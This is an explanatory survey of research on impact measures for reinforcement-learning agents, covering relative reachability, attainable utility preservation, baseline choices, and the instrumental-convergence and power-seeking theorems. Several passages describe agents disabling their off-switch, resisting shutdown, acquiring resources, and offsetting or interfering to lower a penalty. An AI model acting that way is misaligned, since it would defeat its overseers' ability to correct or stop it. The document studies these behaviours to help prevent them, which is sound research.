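# From Attainable Utility Preservation to Formal Power-Seeking Theorems

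## Side effects, convergent goals and the terms needed to discuss them

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for getting a reinforcement-learning agent to do its task without disturbing its surroundings more than the task requires. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by giving it numerical rewards for its actions, so that it learns which behaviour earns the most. AUP reduces the reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue certain goals it has not been asked to pursue. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the method in *Conservative Agency* (2019) and were surprised to find that randomly generated goals worked. Over the next three years Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and several co-authors formally defined power and proved theorems about when optimal behaviour tends to involve seeking it.

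This work grew out of two older problems. Engineers worried about robots that break things while pursuing a goal. Philosophers and a few computer scientists worried that capable agents with quite different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. These concerns seem very different, and much of the work's interest is in how far the same tools can address both.

### The vase in the robot's path

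*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) gave the engineering problem its standard statement for machine learning. It lists "avoiding negative side effects" first among five research problems about accidents. Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes time and knocking it over doesn't reduce the reward.

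The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to forbid it. Amodei and colleagues attribute all such cases to rewards that cover only one aspect of the world. Such a reward implies indifference to every other aspect, so the agent may cause major disruption in exchange for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

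Researchers often compare the difficulty of listing every forbidden effect to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969 for AI systems that reason in formal logic. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) describes it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule states that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Someone has to add that fact, and M actions and N properties require nearly M times N such additions.

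The comparison with the frame problem holds only in part. Logicians have more or less solved their version by assuming that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed. But a robot could predict with certainty that the vase will break and still take the short route, because its reward gives it no reason not to. The problems are similar in that both involve a list too long to write out, either of what an action doesn't change or of what the robot shouldn't change. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call side-effect avoidance a version of the frame problem in this sense, while Amodei and colleagues say only that the two seem related.

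If nobody can write the list, the alternative is a general measure of disturbance. Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to hope for one. Neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over furniture, so a good measure might carry over from task to task. And side effects are probably harmful on average, since they push the world away from a state that people may have arranged to suit themselves. The measure can't simply forbid irreversible change, because some tasks require it. A side effect is a disruption that the task does not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that can cross a room without breaking a vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

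*Concrete Problems* makes two suggestions that matter for later work. The first is an impact measure that penalises "change to the environment", which requires choosing what to compare the changed environment with. The second is to penalise influence itself, since one might prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never means to use the water there. The paper considers a penalty on empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its future, but notes that an agent might then smash a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. A link between side effects and power was therefore already in print in 2016, along with a warning about penalising power naively.

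Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli argued that side effects also matter because designers make mistakes and correct them later. If a factory robot with a faulty reward function wrecks an expensive machine, correcting the reward function won't undo the damage. On this view, the robot should above all avoid losing the ability to do what its designers might later ask of it.

### A decision process in three states

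All of this research uses the same mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, which the vase example can illustrate with three *states*. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In Start, the robot is on the near side of the room and the vase is whole. In Across, the robot is on the far side and the vase is whole. In Broken, the robot is on the far side, the vase is in pieces, and the shards block the way back.

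At each time step the robot takes one of three *actions*: short (straight through the spot where the vase stands), long (around it) or wait. From Start, short leads to Broken and long leads to Across. From Across, short leads to Broken and long leads back to Start. Waiting changes nothing in this example. A do-nothing action like this is called a *no-op*, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A no-op isn't always harmless, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Broken is a *terminal state* because every action taken there leads back to it.

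The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends on the far side and 0 on the near side, and loses 0.1 each time it uses the long way. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount rate* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that waits on the far side forever collects a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Together with the states $S$, the actions $A$ and a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state, the reward function and discount rate make up the Markov decision process $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

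A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from there:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

"Attainable utility" is another name for the same quantity. The *Q-function* gives the value of taking a particular action first and behaving optimally afterwards, where $s'$ is the state that follows:

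$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s')\right].$$

Across and Broken are each worth 10 to the robot, because it can stay on the far side forever in either state. From Start, the three actions compare as follows.

| Action in Start | Next state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| short | Broken | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| long | Across | −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9 |
| wait | Start | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

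The optimal policy breaks the vase to gain a tenth of a point. If the same robot instead receives a reward of 1 for every step during which the vase is whole, Start is worth 10 and Broken is worth 0, so taking the short way loses nearly all of that value. Only the second reward function is sensitive to the damage. AUP's penalty is based on differences of this kind between what an agent could achieve after acting and after doing nothing.

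### Different goals, the same subgoals

The second problem concerns what agents do on purpose. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation, makes the case with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will rate any action that lets this happen very low and act to prevent it. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal.

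The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Even an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to check its count repeatedly, if gathering them had no downside for it.

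Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so serves many of their goals. Summaries of his instrumental convergence thesis usually omit some of its qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything may find nothing worth acquiring.

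The three states show both why the argument is appealing and where it is weak. Broken now means that someone has permanently switched the robot off. Each of three goals gives one point for every step the robot spends in one particular state and nothing otherwise.

| Rewarded state | Value of Start | Value of Across | Value of Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Across | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Off | 9 | 9 | 10 |

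Two of the three goals give the robot a strong reason to stay on, and the third rewards being off. "Most goals favour survival" is true of this list, but only because the list gives each state one goal and counts the goals equally. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom offered a way of counting goals, and philosophers are still reworking the thesis in formal terms, as Tarsney (2025) does in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*.

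*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the first attempt to give the claim a mathematical basis. It describes a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent allots to it. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region, and it carries out the best plan its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if that region's final state doesn't affect the sum.

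Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region, and some plan there yields new resources with no lasting loss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a cheap lunch; their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as was used to build them. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, then every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in that region. The proof is short because extra resources never remove an option and taking them from such a region loses no utility. A further theorem shows that the result still holds for an agent that does care about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

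In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields a unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. It tries to end with as many ones as possible, with ones in some regions counting more than ones in others. If one region has a weight of zero and the other regions hold enough zeros to flip, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent still burns its zeros or turns them into ones until at most one zero remains.

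The model is also a reply to critics who expected advanced agents to find cooperation more useful than conquest, since its agent trades only as long as trade yields more than taking things by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is limited as a guide to real systems. Its agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, so they can represent its death only awkwardly, with a rule that removes every action that has an effect. They also expected readers who already agreed with Omohundro to find the theorems trivial. A larger gap for this report is that the theorems give conditions under which one agent with one utility function will seize resources, but don't measure what share of possible goals meets those conditions. The word "convergent" seems to imply a claim about that share.

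"Indifferent" means the same here as in *Concrete Problems*. The vase is, in effect, a region to which the robot is indifferent. Side effects happen because something that doesn't affect the reward is in the way, and resource grabs happen because such a thing is useful.

### The order of the work

The main papers appeared within about four years.

- June 2018: Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, post the first version of relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach.
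- February 2019: Turner and colleagues post AUP, which looks at attainable rewards where relative reachability looks at reachable states.
- December 2019: Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, post the first version of their paper on power. In the same month *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduces a much larger test environment for side effects, with the remark that AUP and relative reachability need further research before they can run in such places.
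- June 2020: Turner and colleagues get AUP to work in SafeLife.
- December 2021: the power theorems appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- June 2022: *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal policies.

Turner's May 2022 thesis has three chapters on side effects followed by two on power, a neater order than the one in which the work appeared. The first power paper came six months before AUP's success in SafeLife, so that success can't have prompted the theory. The theory more likely began with the 2019 AUP paper, in which five random reward functions were enough to make an agent careful in small gridworlds. In that paper, Turner and colleagues were already asking whether an agent's ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with its ability to achieve others.

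## Relative reachability and the dispute over what to compare the agent with

A penalty for side effects needs a state to compare the agent's situation with, and a formula for how far the situation has drifted from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, called these the baseline and the deviation measure, and pointed out that a designer can choose them separately. At each time step their agent receives

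$$r_t - \beta\, d(s_t; s'_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $s_t$ the current state, $s'_t$ the baseline state, $d$ the deviation measure and $\beta$ the weight on side effects. The penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a large enough reward for an omelette still outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

The dispute that followed was mostly about $s'_t$. An earlier proposal had started from what seems the obvious choice, comparing with whatever would have happened without the agent.

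### A world where nobody switched the machine on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had in mind AI systems far more powerful than a robot that breaks vases. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing what it must not do, they give it the goal

$$U = u - \mu I,$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $I$ measures the system's impact on the world and $\mu$ sets the rate of exchange between them. They put an upper limit on $u$ and none on $I$, so that no amount of success can pay for unlimited disruption.

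Their baseline is the world in which the system never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine that the "on" signal has to cross an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives. The system's impact is the difference between the probable future given $X$ and the probable future given not-$X$.

Counted atom by atom, that difference is always enormous. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as high impact, because any trifle could have swung such an election. They therefore look only at changes that one could predict in advance, and only at a long list of variables, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure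 in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ stands for the values of these variables in world $w$, one version of the penalty is

$$I = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The hope is that no system could take over the world without disturbing some of the variables.

Someone still has to choose what goes on the list. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this line of work, recalls the case of an AI that has slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that over a billion years the planets will drift from their present orbits. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would then add almost nothing to the total. The list therefore has to reflect what people care about, which brings back part of the specification work that Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid.

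Setting $\mu$ is risky too. A designer would start with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until something useful happens. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might skip the safe range. There may be no safe range, since the mere news that the system had done something could affect economic policy or AI research.

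One proposal is to leave deliberate gaps in the impact penalty for effects that people want. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Alice considers only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks Bob's coordinate, so Alice can give the right answer with almost no impact, and the same holds for Bob. Since both are actually on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. This fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can walk around and see each other running.

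None of this was in a form anyone could run. Krakovna and colleagues kept the comparison with inaction, applied it in small Markov decision processes, and replaced the list of variables with the agent's options.

### What each baseline makes the agent do

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$, which the designer knows without running a simulation. It works as long as only the agent changes the world.

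Krakovna and colleagues show how comparing the world with its starting state fails in a *gridworld*, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person, who will eat it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible and takes the world away from its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this *interference* because the agent prevents an event that is unrelated to its task and would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

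The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Computing this baseline requires simulating a history that didn't happen.

A second gridworld shows how this can fail. The belt carries a vase, which will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent can remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Turner and colleagues point out that the inaction baseline also penalizes a single act repeatedly, since the penalty applies for as long as the rescued vase stays intact.

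"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" proposed the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Doing nothing also lets the person eat the sushi, and it is never penalized.

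Turner and colleagues interpret the choice of baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit its users. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. A designer who uses the inaction baseline trusts processes that were under way at the start, while one who uses the stepwise baseline trusts processes, including the people around the agent, that keep adjusting to what the agent does.

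The stepwise baseline has its own weakness with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase breaks several steps later. By then it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for the break. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. A model of the environment simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing, one starting from its actual state and one from the baseline state. The vase hits the ground in the first future, while the agent still holds it in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

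Turner and colleagues use a numerical example to argue for rollouts. An agent will shut down after two steps unless it first disables its off-switch, and the penalty depends on how much reward it could collect if it received 1 for every step it stayed on. With a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because optimal value is calculated assuming the best possible behaviour from the next step on, when the agent can still disable the switch. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1 for an act that decides whether the agent stays on. If rollouts extend both futures until the shutdown would have happened, the values compared are 250 and 0.

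### From unreachable to relatively reachable

For the deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$C(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, $\gamma$ if the trip takes one step, and 0 if no route exists. An undiscounted version ignores travel time and uses the highest probability of ever arriving.

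One obvious measure is the *unreachability* of the baseline, meaning how hard it is for the agent to get to the baseline state from where it is:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - C(s_t; s'_t).$$

*Relative reachability* instead looks at every state. It averages the losses in reachability compared with the baseline, and ignores the gains:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(C(s'_t; s) - C(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

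The robot and vase example from the previous section is a convenient test. The robot is in Start, the baseline is to wait there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Action | States harder to reach than from Start | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| short (breaks the vase) | Start by 1, Across by 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 / 3 ≈ 0.63 |
| long (goes around) | Start by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 3 ≈ 0.03 |

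The short way was worth a tenth of a point more than the detour. If the relative reachability penalty is applied once, when the robot acts, the detour is better for any $\beta$ above about 0.17, and the robot still crosses the room until $\beta$ passes about 267. The safe range that Armstrong and Levinstein feared might not exist is wide in this case, because the damage is severe and avoiding it gives up little reward.

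Both measures work when there is only one vase. Suppose instead that a room has two vases and the agent has no reason to break either. Breaking one makes the starting state unreachable, so unreachability rises to its maximum of 1 and stays there. Breaking the second vase then adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *magnitude insensitivity*. It matters most for tasks that require an irreversible action, because after that action the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage.

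The relative reachability penalty rises with each vase broken, but by less each time. The two vases make four possible states. In the undiscounted version, breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, and breaking the other adds a third, so the penalty goes from 0.5 to 0.75. In a room with a hundred vases, each breakage halves the number of arrangements the agent can still bring about, and after $k$ breakages the penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, while breaking the last ninety adds less than 0.001 in total. The formula meets the requirement that each irreversible act should add something, but a designer who cares equally about every vase would want a different one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which people's feedback could help to set.

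The same problem arises in a third gridworld, where a box is in the agent's way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. Pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it return to the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is much lower for the longer route, because the agent can still move the box to nearly any position.

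### Every combination in three gridworlds

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues revised the paper, adding *stepwise relative reachability* to its title, and tested every pairing of baseline and deviation measure. The deviation measures included AUP's measure of attainable utility, of which relative reachability is a special case. The researchers also varied whether the penalty covers losses only or any change.

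The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects the estimates after each move. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It explored less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues scored the last 100 episodes with a function that encodes what the designer really wanted and that the agent never saw, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

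| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | fails box | fails vase and box | fails box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | fails box | fails box | fails box |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | fails sushi | passes all | passes all |
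| Relative reachability, any change | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, losses only | fails sushi | mixed on vase | passes all |
| Attainable utility, any change | fails sushi | fails vase | passes all |

The unreachability penalty passes the sushi test by accident when the baseline is the starting state. The agent can never return to that state, so the penalty stays at its maximum whatever the agent does and only encourages it to finish sooner. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a forum summary of DeepMind's blog post on these experiments, calls this arguably the wrong reason to pass.

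The table supports penalties less than it might seem to. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those worlds test whether a penalty makes the agent worse. Only the box world, where the agent with no penalty scored 0, tests whether a penalty helps. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever gave the highest hidden score. A failure in the table is therefore good evidence against that combination, since none of the eight values worked. A pass shows only that at least one value worked, and a designer without access to the hidden score would have to guess which.

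### Why the paper changed its baseline

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues used the inaction baseline and blamed offsetting on the deviation measure. Symmetric penalties like Armstrong and Levinstein's penalize preventing an event as much as causing it, so they penalize an agent for saving the vase. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't have this problem. An agent that takes the vase off the belt can always put it back, so it has lost no options, incurs no penalty and has nothing to offset. The 2019 results confirmed this, since the inaction baseline with undiscounted relative reachability still passes all three tests.

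The measure was now expected to penalise reversible changes as well as irreversible ones. An undiscounted measure ignores everything that the agent could undo, however long that would take. Discounting penalises these changes too, but it also gives a small penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because states with the vase on the belt are now a step further away. The agent can remove that penalty by putting the vase back, and discounted relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that penalising reversible changes as well requires the stepwise baseline.

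In a fourth gridworld, the agent can disable its off-switch to reach its goal. With the inaction baseline, the versions that count only losses disable the switch, while the versions that count any change leave it alone. The vase world requires counting only losses, so no combination with the inaction baseline behaves well in all four worlds. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test the stepwise baseline in the fourth world because their method for rollouts assumed a deterministic environment.

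Turner's group had published the stepwise baseline that February, and each team ran its own ablation study, which changes one component of a method at a time. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that the results were similar except for the starting state baseline in the off-switch world. It also calls stepwise inaction "a better baseline", and for at least a few months the question seemed settled.

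### The winding road and the open door

Doubts about the stepwise baseline had already appeared in the revised paper. If a self-driving car does nothing at any moment on a winding road, it crashes, so the baseline is a crash, and spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty by comparison. Krakovna's slides for a 2019 talk (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list among the open questions whether the stepwise baseline can work when the default outcome is bad, and how to define inaction outside toy environments.

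Krakovna went further in a July 2020 forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which describes an agent that must open its front door to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, strangers may walk in. An inaction rollout can penalize the agent for that risk when it opens the door. Once the door is open, though, it would stay open if the agent did nothing, so closing it doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

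The post also describes a car that must accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps rolling at a constant speed toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. When the agent accelerates, it receives a penalty for the predicted collision. After that, running the light is the default, so braking would probably add an extra penalty as a deviation from it.

Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, including the desirable kinds. Krakovna distinguishes effects that were only a means to the task, like the open door, which the agent should undo, from effects that were the point of the task, like the rescued vase, which it should leave alone. No baseline can make this distinction without information about the task.

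Krakovna proposed going back to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to make the distinction. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the vase is whole, rather than once for taking it off the belt, so putting the vase back on the belt would forfeit later rewards. Designers can't list everything an agent should avoid in a reward function, but it's reasonable to expect them to specify what it should achieve. If such a reward isn't feasible and rewards are rare, the inaction baseline could restart each time the agent earns one, so that the agent is compared with having done nothing since the rescue.

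Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a theoretical basis for this return to inaction. They start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to complete a future task, defined as reaching a randomly drawn goal state. Used alone, this reward makes the agent take the sushi off the belt, since some future tasks involve sushi.

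To prevent that, they add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both set out for the random goal, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to goal $i$, then in a deterministic world the reward for that goal is

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(s'_t))}.$$

They also define interference formally. An added reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy collects more of it than the default policy of doing nothing. Their reward creates no such incentive, because the larger of the two step counts is never smaller than $N_i(s'_t)$. The agent therefore can't get more reward than it would in the baseline state, which is where doing nothing leaves it. In deterministic worlds, the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability.

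In the gridworld experiments, the exact version of this method caused no interference and no side effects wherever it could be computed. An agent given an extra reward for being able to return to the start did much worse. It still pushed the box into the corner, and it caused two and three side effects per episode in two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where collecting coins is itself irreversible. The exact method ran out of memory on the larger puzzle, but a neural-network approximation was able to run and caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the agent with no extra reward.

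These results support the method but not the choice of baseline. Krakovna and colleagues did not test a stepwise version, and none of their gridworlds has a door that the agent ought to close. They base their recommendation to apply the baseline from the beginning of the episode on the door example, adding a wind that knocks over a vase in the house if the door stays open. Their argument is good, but showing that the stepwise baseline fails does not show that the alternative succeeds.

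In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) thought that rewarding the agent for a completed task didn't solve offsetting, in which the agent undoes its work to reduce its impact penalty. If the reward is high enough to stop the agent from undoing the task, it may also be high enough to make the agent ignore damage in the states that follow. Many tasks also have no moment of completion and give reward along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward for as long as a vase is whole has a new reason to resist being switched off, which is a problem for research on agents that accept correction. Lindner and colleagues called offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

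They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to undo anything except the effects of reaching its goal. A program could then use Krakovna's distinction between means and ends, provided that someone has the graph and the task has a clear goal state. They left other tasks as an open question.

Part of the disagreement is about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, and inaction often isn't safe. The inaction baseline also has trouble with the winding road, since an agent might take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, and doing nothing would then lead to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad, and is used only to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. On their view, a crash that would have happened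 without the agent is not the agent's side effect. That is sensible for a cleaning robot and a sleeping cat on a high shelf, but it gives little guidance for an agent whose job is to prevent a crash.

The two papers also take opposite approaches to chance. Small actions have large and unpredictable consequences in the real world, so the actual future will differ greatly from any single simulated future without the agent. A penalty that counts all those differences would stop the agent from doing anything. Lindner and colleagues therefore revive Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, averaged over everything else that might happen.

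Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should let the accident happen in that one case and leave the vase alone in the other nine. To do both, its behavior must be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, because an average over occasions does not show whether the person would have knocked over the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers that drive the environment, but concede that it is unclear how to do so outside a simulation.

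The replies to Krakovna's 2020 post include other proposed baselines. Comparing the agent with its own current state, before it acts, would let it recognize that hitting a pedestrian is a bigger change than braking. Turner replied that this gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, since a running agent would incur a large penalty for letting itself be switched off. Turner also suggested training a simple policy that keeps the car on the road and does little else, and using it as the baseline instead of inaction. Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, because it may accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later, even if it would never have used the options it gives up.

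By March 2023 some points were no longer in dispute. Naiff and Goel reject the starting state as a baseline because of interference, and they treat relative reachability and AUP as members of one family of measures. They still present the choice of baseline as an open problem. As a compromise, they have the agent plan several steps at once and compare the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to close a door it opened during that period, but no reason to reverse something it did long ago, which could do harm if people have since made decisions that depend on it. Effects that appear after the period ends would still go unpenalized, and so would smashing a vase that the agent had rescued a few steps earlier.

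The baseline mattered less to Turner than to Krakovna. In the same replies, Turner separates two purposes of impact measures: to stop advanced AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale, and to keep them from breaking vases and running over cats. Turner thought the second was "a lost cause" without the first, at least for a superhuman agent, and that fully achieving it would require some knowledge of what people value. Stopping power-seeking might not require that knowledge, and Turner had spent the previous year trying to understand mathematically why power-seeking happens.

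## How attainable utility preservation calculates its penalty

Turner intended AUP to serve both of these purposes from the start. The 2018 forum post that introduced it, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, presented it as a way to keep an agent's impact low and to weaken three of the drives on Omohundro's list: self-improvement, self-protection and resource acquisition. In *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, the post that announced the first draft of the 2019 paper, Turner recounts taking the idea of attainable utility from AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal all-purpose agent, and noticing only months later how closely it resembled an ordinary Q-value. The paper drops the more general setting and builds the whole penalty from Q-functions.

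### Reward design as a repeated game

Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent finds and follows the policy that earns the most under it, and the designers correct the function based on what happens. The next round starts in the state the previous round ended in. The aim is to keep the agent's *regret* low over the whole game. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent collects and the most it could have collected, both measured by the reward function the designers should have written.

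A factory robot loses only one round by making a mistake such as going to the wrong place, but breaking a machine reduces what it can collect in every later round that needs the machine. To keep regret low, the robot has to stay able to pursue the correct goal even though it doesn't know what that goal is.

AUP relies on the fact that damage rarely affects just one goal. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine rules out every product it could have made. A robot that preserves its ability to pursue an arbitrary collection of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if the correct one isn't in the collection.

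The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues starts from a similar idea, but its second task is new, whereas in Turner's game the first reward function was wrong. A new task can wait until the agent finishes, but correcting a mistake may require interrupting it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner agreed that AUP's usefulness depends on people being able to correct the agent. Without correction, the agent would pursue the wrong goal more gently but indefinitely.

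### From auxiliary rewards to a penalty

The designers supply a task reward function $R$ and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. In the gridworld experiments the auxiliary functions are random: each one assigns every state a number between 0 and 1. For each auxiliary function the agent learns a Q-function, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, which estimates how much of that reward it could collect if it took action $a$ now and then devoted itself to $R_i$. It never does devote itself to $R_i$. It uses the estimates only to see how much an action would change what it could achieve:

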